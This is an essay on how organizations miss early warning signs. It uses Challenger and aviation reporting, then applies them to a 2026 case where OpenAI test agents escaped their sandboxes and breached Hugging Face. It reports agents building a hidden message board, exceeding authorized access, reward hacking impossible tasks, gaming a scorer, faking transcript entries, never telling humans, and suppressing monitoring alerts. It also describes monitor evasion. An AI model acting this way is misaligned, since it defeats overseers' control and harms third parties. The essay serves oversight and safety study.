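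Some people keep quiet about problems even when their current boss hasn't threatened them. James Detert and Amy Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) describes unspoken rules that people bring to work, such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The second rule filters out early signs of misalignment almost by definition, because early signs are ambiguous. It especially restricts people who work with opaque models, because the first sign may be a feeling that the answers have changed.

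Silence was only part of the problem at Thiokol. In July 1985 another engineer, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that without immediate action they risked losing a flight. The vice president set up the team the next month. By October, Boisjoly and Ebeling had both complained in writing that the team was not getting the help it needed.

### Four hand-overs

Even people who are willing to speak don't pass on everything, and small losses add up. Suppose a tester notices something odd in a model's behavior. The tester tells a team leader, who tells a product manager, who tells the head of safety, who tells the executive able to stop the release. If each of the four passes on a weak sign with probability 0.7, the chance that it arrives is

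0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

Each person in this chain drops three in ten weak warning signs, which isn't especially careless and may be reasonable for someone who hears many of them.

Now suppose the tester can also write directly to the executive, and that this works half the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38, so the sign arrives 62 percent of the time. To do as well without the direct route, each of the four people would have to pass on 89 percent of weak signs, which would be difficult. Removing two of the hand-overs instead would raise the sign's chance of arriving to only 49 percent.

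The two routes may not be independent. If the tester is too embarrassed to tell the team leader, the tester probably won't write to an executive either. In the worst case, the chain fails every time the direct route does, and the total chance of the warning getting through is 50 percent instead of 62. A direct route helps more if it starts with someone else, such as a customer or a second tester.

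The calculation also assumes that a sign either arrives whole or disappears, whereas in practice each summary along the way may weaken it.

### A thousand false alarms

A sign that reaches the right person may arrive along with hundreds of others. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month and 10 of these involve real misalignment. An automatic monitor flags 90 percent of the real cases and, by mistake, 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

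9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percent.

A responder who assumes that each alarm is false will be right 99 percent of the time. Checking all of them at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, or about one full-time job. A responder who also has other work will skim the alarms and dismiss most of them, and it would be unfair to call this negligent.

It may still be a bad arrangement for the company. If a ten-minute check costs $20, checking every alarm pays for itself if a missed case does more than about $2,200 of damage. A responder whose manager counts closed alarms has no reason to do that calculation. If a second monitor with the same error rates rechecked the flagged tasks, about 8 real cases and 10 false ones would remain, but only if the two monitors made their mistakes independently, which they probably wouldn't if they were built on the same model.

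The responder's habits can also go out of date. If a new version of the model misbehaves ten times as often, true alarms rise from 9 to 90, but the total number of alarms rises by only 8 percent. The workload feels much the same, so a responder who learned to dismiss alarms during a year of mostly false ones will keep dismissing them.

NASA's staff had a similar problem. According to Vaughan, many shuttle parts had anomalies on every mission, so a damaged O-ring did not stand out. Staff did stop flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct.

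### Whether the signs were clear only afterwards

Many unexplained observations turn out to mean nothing, and people forget them. After a disaster, investigators look for the few that pointed to it, and these then seem obvious. Vaughan accepts this and writes that neither the O-ring damage nor the foam looked like a signal of danger until after the accidents. On this view, it is unfair to blame an organization for missing a sign, and perhaps impossible to learn much from such accidents.

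An organization can be judged on whether it looked into a warning sign, whatever the sign turned out to mean. In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator called for a formal review of how the booster joints sealed, and Thiokol didn't give its final answer until August 1985. That was too slow for a part whose failure, according to NASA's own list, could kill the crew, and it would have been too slow even if Challenger had landed safely.

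The erosion of 0.171 inches is an even clearer example, because NASA had calculated a maximum of 0.090. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this showed the analysis of that joint "wasn't any good" and made the analysis of the other joints suspect too. Anyone could have drawn that conclusion in June 1985. Mulloy replied that they had traced the damage to a leak check done at too low a pressure, and had since raised the pressure. So NASA did investigate, but it settled for an explanation that let the flights continue.

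No organization can investigate every warning sign, so a fair judgment of it also depends on how it chose which ones to pursue. It would be reasonable to expect an organization to put more effort into signs that could mean serious harm, and to write down why it dropped a sign. A company could appear to meet this standard by writing hasty reasons, much as Power would predict, so somebody has to read a few of them.

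A related and harder objection is that Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen mostly studied organizations that had a disaster, and many others may have had the same faults without one. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This shows that the process is common, but not how often it leads to disaster.

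The evidence is thinner still for AI companies. Barkett and colleagues admit that the patterns they see there, such as safety researchers leaving and safety policies changing repeatedly, would also fit companies that were learning as they went. They suggest checking whether the policy changes follow new safety findings or moves by competitors. By that test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause looks more like normalization, because the company justified it largely by what rivals would do. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's standard slipped gradually.

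Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, apply the theories of Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen to that year's incidents with AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. They find that Turner's idea of incubation fits the OpenAI case, but call normalization of deviance only a hypothesis, because one episode at each company can't show that people repeatedly accepted anomalies. Testing it would take a record like the Commission's of each anomaly, who accepted it and what they knew at the time.

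## The warning signs before the 2026 Hugging Face breach

On July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July. In a technical report on August 26, OpenAI gave dates for what the agents had done since April and for some of what its staff had noticed.

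The test was a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI tested them without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. But the agents all shared one service, an internal store of software packages called Artifactory, from which they could install tools. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

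### What staff saw, and when

On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board.

Around May 26, agents found a way to reach the internet through the store. At about the same time, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, what the team concluded, what it did or whom it told. Agents were still sending requests to outside sites through the store on June 4, so any action the team took had not closed that route.

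The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the stronger claim that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting out. OpenAI's own wording is narrower. The difference matters because one team can know something for weeks without the people who could act on it hearing about it.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert after detecting scans of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

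The agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before. They used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4, and responders seem to have discovered the administrator access only on July 5. This time OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online. On July 6 they told Artifactory's maker about the flaw, and the hacking tests resumed the next day. According to OpenAI, the "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" were not aware at the time of the message board or the significance of the messages.

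By shortly after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

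Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' part in the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

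At 12:03 on July 19, an alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems finally led the company to its own agents. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

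| Date | Who had the sign | How they treated it | What they decided | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An unnamed internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say |
| June 27 | Security responders and on-call staff | Network scanning by a hacking test | The test could continue | Response leaders, who were still unaware of the message board on July 5–6 |
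| July 5–6 | Incident responders and their leaders | An outage, then a compromised server | Repair the store and resume tests on July 7 | The leaders, about the message board |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Another company's break-in | Ask whether OpenAI's data was safe | Both companies, about who the intruder was |
| July 19–20 | Security responders | Unusual account activity, then an attack by OpenAI's agents | Stop the tests and tell Hugging Face | – |

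The breach came 46 days after the internal team's observation, 14 days after the June alert, and four days after the tests restarted.

### A flaw with an owner and a behavior without one

OpenAI responded to the outage quickly and, for a compromised server, fairly well. Within two days it had rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. Security teams have done this kind of work for decades, and everyone involved knows whom to contact.

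No such routine existed for a model that had learned to look for other agents and enlist their help. Like the engineer who restarted the spoofing model, OpenAI's responders fixed the part of the problem their own department understood. OpenAI now writes that such behavior doesn't always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can require people from several specialist teams.

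The category affected what the repair could achieve. Rebuilding the store wiped the old messages but did not change what the model had learned. Agents running on July 8 used a model that had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. They found a different place in the store to write, and the new message board appeared less than three days after the rebuilt store came online.

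If the leaders had thought of the outage as a problem with the model, they might have asked before July 7 why agents on separate tasks were working together, whether the same thing had happened in training, and whether the model would try again in a repaired environment. They might have answered the last question with a small trial of a few dozen agents. Instead, according to METR, OpenAI started several large experiments that together involved at least tens of thousands of agents.

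### What the later review found

Much of the evidence was in plain English, because the agents often wrote explicitly about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI's monitoring of this reasoning had gaps, and had focused more on staff's use of its models for coding than on research work. As a result, the company watched the models that employees used every day more closely than an experimental one that few people had used.

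After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs. In part of one training run for the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its software had no way to set one. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

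The same review looked at unauthorized messages between agents during training. The overall rate stayed about the same, but more serious violations, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply. Regular reports of the overall rate would not have shown this increase.

Impossible tasks made the problem much worse. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Compared with one of the other 700, an unsolved task was therefore

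(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. A persistent agent with a task it can't do and a large budget has little left to try except cheating. The risk also rose with the size of the budget: the longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

Before the breach, OpenAI could have listed the tasks that no model had ever solved, which takes only minutes. Removing those tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat, and reading a few transcripts of attempts at them would have been an efficient way to look for cheating. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and METR reports their estimate as roughly 30 to 40 percent. If that estimate is right, some of the impossible tasks have correct answers on record, which the models must have got in an unintended way.

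OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the monitors were tested on the incident that the people improving them had studied most, so the result may overstate how well they would detect the next one. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had already received two alerts by then, and they let the tests continue after the first and restarted them after the second.

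### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend six days at its offices reading the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board from July 8 to July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

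METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their work. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. Most of their work after that went into finding out how the scorer worked, and they thought Hugging Face might hold some clues. OpenAI's account emphasizes a more obvious motive, stealing the answers to the test.

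They were wrong about the scorer, and much of the effort behind the attack went into getting around a transcript check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. An agent could have submitted its generated answer and passed.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, about 60 percent were mostly after the scorer and 30 percent mostly after solutions. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

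The agents' motive affects where alarms should go. A company that expects agents to steal answers will put its alarms around the answer files, but agents trying to look honest to a scorer will tamper with records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The experiments were small, and METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript, but an investigator who relies on transcripts would still want to know about the faked entries.

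None of the agents told a human about the attack. METR searched its transcripts and found between three and six cases of an agent considering it. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI therefore depended on its staff and monitors to notice the attack.

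### Why nobody stopped the tests

By OpenAI's own account, the responders of June 27 knew about the message board, but nine days later the leaders in charge of the response did not. OpenAI had little reason to invent either fact. One explanation is that the information was lost in a hand-over, as Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy would predict. OpenAI doesn't say whether the June responders wrote a report, whether anyone read one, or whether any of them also worked on the July outage.

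Failing to pass on warning signs can do a lot of damage even when each sign is weak. Suppose staff initially put the chance that agents are jointly breaking out of a test at 1 percent, and that the internet access, the message board and the compromised server are each five times as likely if the agents are breaking out as if they are not. The starting odds are 1 to 99. Seeing one sign should raise them to 5 to 99, or about 5 percent, and seeing all three should raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56 percent. Three teams that each saw one sign could all reasonably continue a test that someone who saw all three would stop. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. A badly configured package store could produce several of them at once, in which case the true figure would be lower.

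But a lost hand-over doesn't explain the June 27 advice, because the people who gave it could see the scanning and the message board.

They may have made a reasonable call about something new. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a network scan would have looked much less alarming there than in ordinary office work. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorization, so in late June nobody could have said how often an improvised message board leads to a break-in. But California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

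Each side has a point, depending on the date. Cheating by the models was certainly foreseeable, since OpenAI has published research on it for a decade. An attack by 700 agents on another company was much harder to foresee on June 27. The decision to carry on is harder to defend by July 7, because OpenAI then knew that agents had taken control of a server they were only supposed to download software from. Waiting another week to find out why would have done little harm compared with what happened.

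Staff may also have become used to models cheating, as NASA's engineers became used to damaged seals. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. It adds that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to say where cheating begins. People who see several cases of cheating a week will tend to treat the next odd behavior as another case. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard its staff used. Showing that the standard slipped would require earlier cases for comparison, such as a test that staff stopped in January for something they allowed in June.

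The evidence is weakest for pressure to keep testing. Tests resumed about two days after responders began work on the outage, which is fast. Insurance Journal describes OpenAI as preparing to go public, which can make a company impatient. But OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, and nobody has shown that the on-call staff were worried about one.

A milder form of pressure fits the facts better. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", which suggests that tests continued unless somebody had a good enough reason to stop them. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar default on the night before the Challenger launch. An early warning sign will rarely be enough to overturn such a default. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most serious alerts.

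It seems most likely that staff made a questionable but understandable judgment in June and that the hand-over in July failed to correct it. It is impossible to know whether leaders would have kept the tests closed if they had known about the message board, since they might have agreed with the on-call staff.

### How much rests on OpenAI's word

METR's investigation can't settle these questions, because OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside the agreed scope. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and METR saw only one transcript from before July 6. Its findings therefore include a lot about what agents did during the attack but almost nothing about what staff did before it.

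The part that METR did investigate is also open to some doubt. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They caught no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by the conclusions.

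Almost all the evidence of who knew what comes from OpenAI, which was already in legal trouble when it published. By then 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI therefore had good reason to choose its words carefully, and "an internal team observed" is a careful phrase. But it also volunteered some embarrassing facts, including the May observation and the June advice, and admitted that with hindsight some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. It also left out the reasoning of the staff on call, which matters more for understanding how warnings are passed on.

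Regulators might not have heard about the early signs. The European Union requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that this duty begins once a model is on the market. The research model that did most of the damage was never put on the market.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law.

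According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, the public has heard about roughly a third of them at most. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since the two counts could use different definitions or cover different periods. A list of the incidents would be the best available evidence on whether staff had grown used to such behavior, provided it gave the date of each incident, who dealt with it and whether they stopped the test.

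Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes two more of Bonta's points. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. If agents can suppress alerts, a company can't assume that an absence of alerts means nothing is wrong, and it needs a separate way to check that its monitoring still works.

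OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The remarks Boone quotes don't address the 80 incidents.

METR gives some support to the claim that OpenAI is not alone, noting that agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards. That makes it less likely that the behavior comes from something peculiar to OpenAI's training. But the existence of similar cases elsewhere is a poor defense of the decisions in June and July, because on-call staff should have instructions for a problem that every laboratory knows about.

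No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, the on-call notes from June 27 may be the most informative. They should show whether anyone argued for stopping the test, and whether anyone reported the message board to the people who were in charge nine days later.

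## Practices that bring warning signs to people who can act

At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board did not travel from the on-call staff to the leaders in charge of the July response in time. US airlines had a similar problem in 1974, except that the information stayed within one company instead of one team. On December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

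### Reports without names

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by paying for a national system for reporting near misses. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA doesn't investigate or punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976, and according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it still follows its original principles of voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting and an independent operator.

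NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how analysts handle a report, for example when a pilot misreads a confusing chart and flies too low. The pilot fills in a form, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are mostly former pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the chart could mislead others, they send an alert without the pilot's name to whoever can correct it. They combine reports of the same event and pick some for closer study, which may include phoning the pilot. Then they return the part of the form with the pilot's name, destroy the original, and put a version without the name in a database that anyone can search.

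The pilot gets some protection in return. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days. It has sent over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Some alerts lead to small, useful fixes. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it, so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

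A reporting system needs enough staff to read the reports. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the director of NASA's reporting system at the time said that its funding had been flat since 1997, and staff were fully processing only 20 percent of reports. NASA also has no authority to correct a hazard itself, so an alert achieves nothing if the recipient ignores it.

An AI company, or several together, could copy most of this system. Keeping reporters anonymous would be harder, because in a team of six a description of what happened often identifies the person who saw it. Immunity would also be harder to offer. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an AI company's staff mostly fear their employer, so the employer would have to promise immunity. However, the company could delete the reporter's name and still keep the model's transcript, which is better evidence than a pilot's memory.

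### Why a rising count can be good news

In 2023 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was on course to receive more than 100,000 reports, about 52 percent more than in 2020. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* relays NASA's view that this was a good sign. That view is plausible because the number of reports depends both on how often things go wrong and on how often people report them.

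Suppose an AI company's models noticeably misbehave 100 times in one quarter and staff report 20 percent of the cases. In the next quarter, the models misbehave 50 times and staff report 60 percent. Reports have risen from 20 to 30 even though misbehavior has halved.

A falling count of reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because airlines flew much less during the pandemic. A company that rewards managers for low counts will receive few reports regardless of how its models behave.

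### The helicopter route in Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the investigators' analysis, including a long list of earlier warnings.

In one reporting program, pilots described 85 close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Radar data showed that helicopters on two of the routes past the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Pilots also filed reports in other programs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but voluntary reports clearly missed many close calls.

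The FAA also had software that automatically flagged risky encounters. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, but two aircraft can come very close while both obey them.

After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of local controllers proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where collisions were more likely. The FAA refused because hotspots were for movement on the ground. Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why the route stayed where it was.

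The warnings had therefore reached the right organization, and NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticizes the FAA for not acting on them. A reporting system needs a named person who must answer each serious warning and give a reason. The FAA's reason for refusing the hotspots was poor, and someone could have challenged it if the FAA had required a senior official to defend it.

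Fear made things worse, and some staff were willing to speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. The Washington Examiner's article *NTSB* quotes a speaker at the board's hearing who said management "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad."

### A pause unless the alarm is false

Near-miss reports can take weeks to lead to changes, which is too slow when a model is breaking out of a test. Somebody needs a *decision right*, the recognized authority to make a given decision, such as stopping the test immediately. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to write down who has that authority.

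OpenAI's monitors read models' written reasoning and check their actions. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

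On June 27 the tests continued because nobody had shown a need to stop them, so the new rule reverses the burden of proof. A rough calculation supports this. If a day's pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a break-out costing $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1 percent chance of being real.

The rule might also have helped on July 19. Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause after half an hour would have come about two hours before the theft. But the alert showed only some unusual activity by internal accounts, so staff might not have classed it as severe.

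As of its August report, OpenAI was still developing its framework for defining severity. It plans to include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, which should cover another message board. It was also still deciding who may isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Authority over restarts may matter most, because in July OpenAI resumed the tests about two days after it began investigating the outage.

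The word "false" could weaken the rule. The June 27 alert was accurate, because agents were scanning the network, but staff let the test continue. Under the new rule, a responder could call a similar alert false because hacking is expected during a hacking test. OpenAI could prevent this by counting an alert as false only if the reported activity did not happen. A responder who thought the activity was real but harmless would then need a second person to agree.

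Frequent false alarms would weaken it too. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of air traffic controllers' conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. In one study, controllers did not respond to 44 percent of the alerts near airports, and nothing went wrong in those cases. If false alarms have made people at OpenAI pause five good experiments in a month, they will be under pressure to judge the sixth alarm false.

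Having to write down a reason for a risky decision may help people consider the risk. Supervisors in the Washington tower used to have to log the time and the reason whenever they gave one controller both the helicopter and the airplane traffic. The tower dropped this requirement in 2023, and the investigators concluded that supervisors then became less likely to consider the risk. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision. An AI company could ask anyone who lets a test continue after a severe alert to write two sentences explaining why.

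In OpenAI's own retrospective test, its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. If that result is right, the pause rule would have given them plenty of time. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

### What METR saw at four companies

An outside examiner can look for problems that a company's own rules don't cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR examined whole companies, whereas most outside tests cover one model shortly before its release.

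METR assessed whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

Part of the evidence came from past incidents, including some that companies had reported privately to METR. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it tried to conceal. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. This collection is probably the AI industry's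 closest equivalent to the ASRS database, because it combines near misses from several companies.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behavior but varied in quality, and that an agent could disable or fool them. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and evaded the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes in the same way. METR therefore thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to evade them.

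The report came out on May 19, a week before a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet. METR had warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, which was a good forecast. METR could not have warned OpenAI about the message board, because the agents first posted two months after the assessment period ended. An examiner who visits once a year can tell directors what kind of trouble to expect, but staff still have to notice it when it happens.

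The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymize their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

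Any company could also withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of its information. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. If METR named the participants at the start of its next assessment, which it tentatively plans for late 2026, readers could see a withdrawal. Some companies might then refuse to join, but their refusal would also be informative.

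### What the law requires

Reporting laws apply whether or not a company wants to take part. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which include incident reporting for the most powerful models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis.

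One category in the statute requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That is much closer to an early sign of misalignment, although a company could dispute whether the risk is "materially" greater.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

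Two other parts of the law could bring in information earlier. Members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents. The statute text on Counsel Stack also provides for large developers to send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The rules differ most in their deadlines and in how they treat staff who speak up:

| Law | In force | Deadline for an incident report | Protection for staff |
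|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Staff who work on critical safety risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None of its own; general labor law applies |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | EU whistleblower law, since August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. This requirement would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

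Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed its protection for whistleblowers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The final law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something strange may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of law.

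The danger also has to be "specific and substantial" unless the employee is reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. Early signs are ambiguous, so the person who sees one often can't say whether the danger meets that standard. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and report on it to their directors every quarter. This channel may be more useful for reporting early signs than the right to go to the attorney general.

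There is little evidence yet of how much anyone uses these laws. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI rules in other places. One of those choices is how much detail to publish. The law calls for anonymized and aggregated information, but a table of totals would be much less useful to another company's engineers than the short accounts in the ASRS database.

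### Can an organization learn to avoid accidents?

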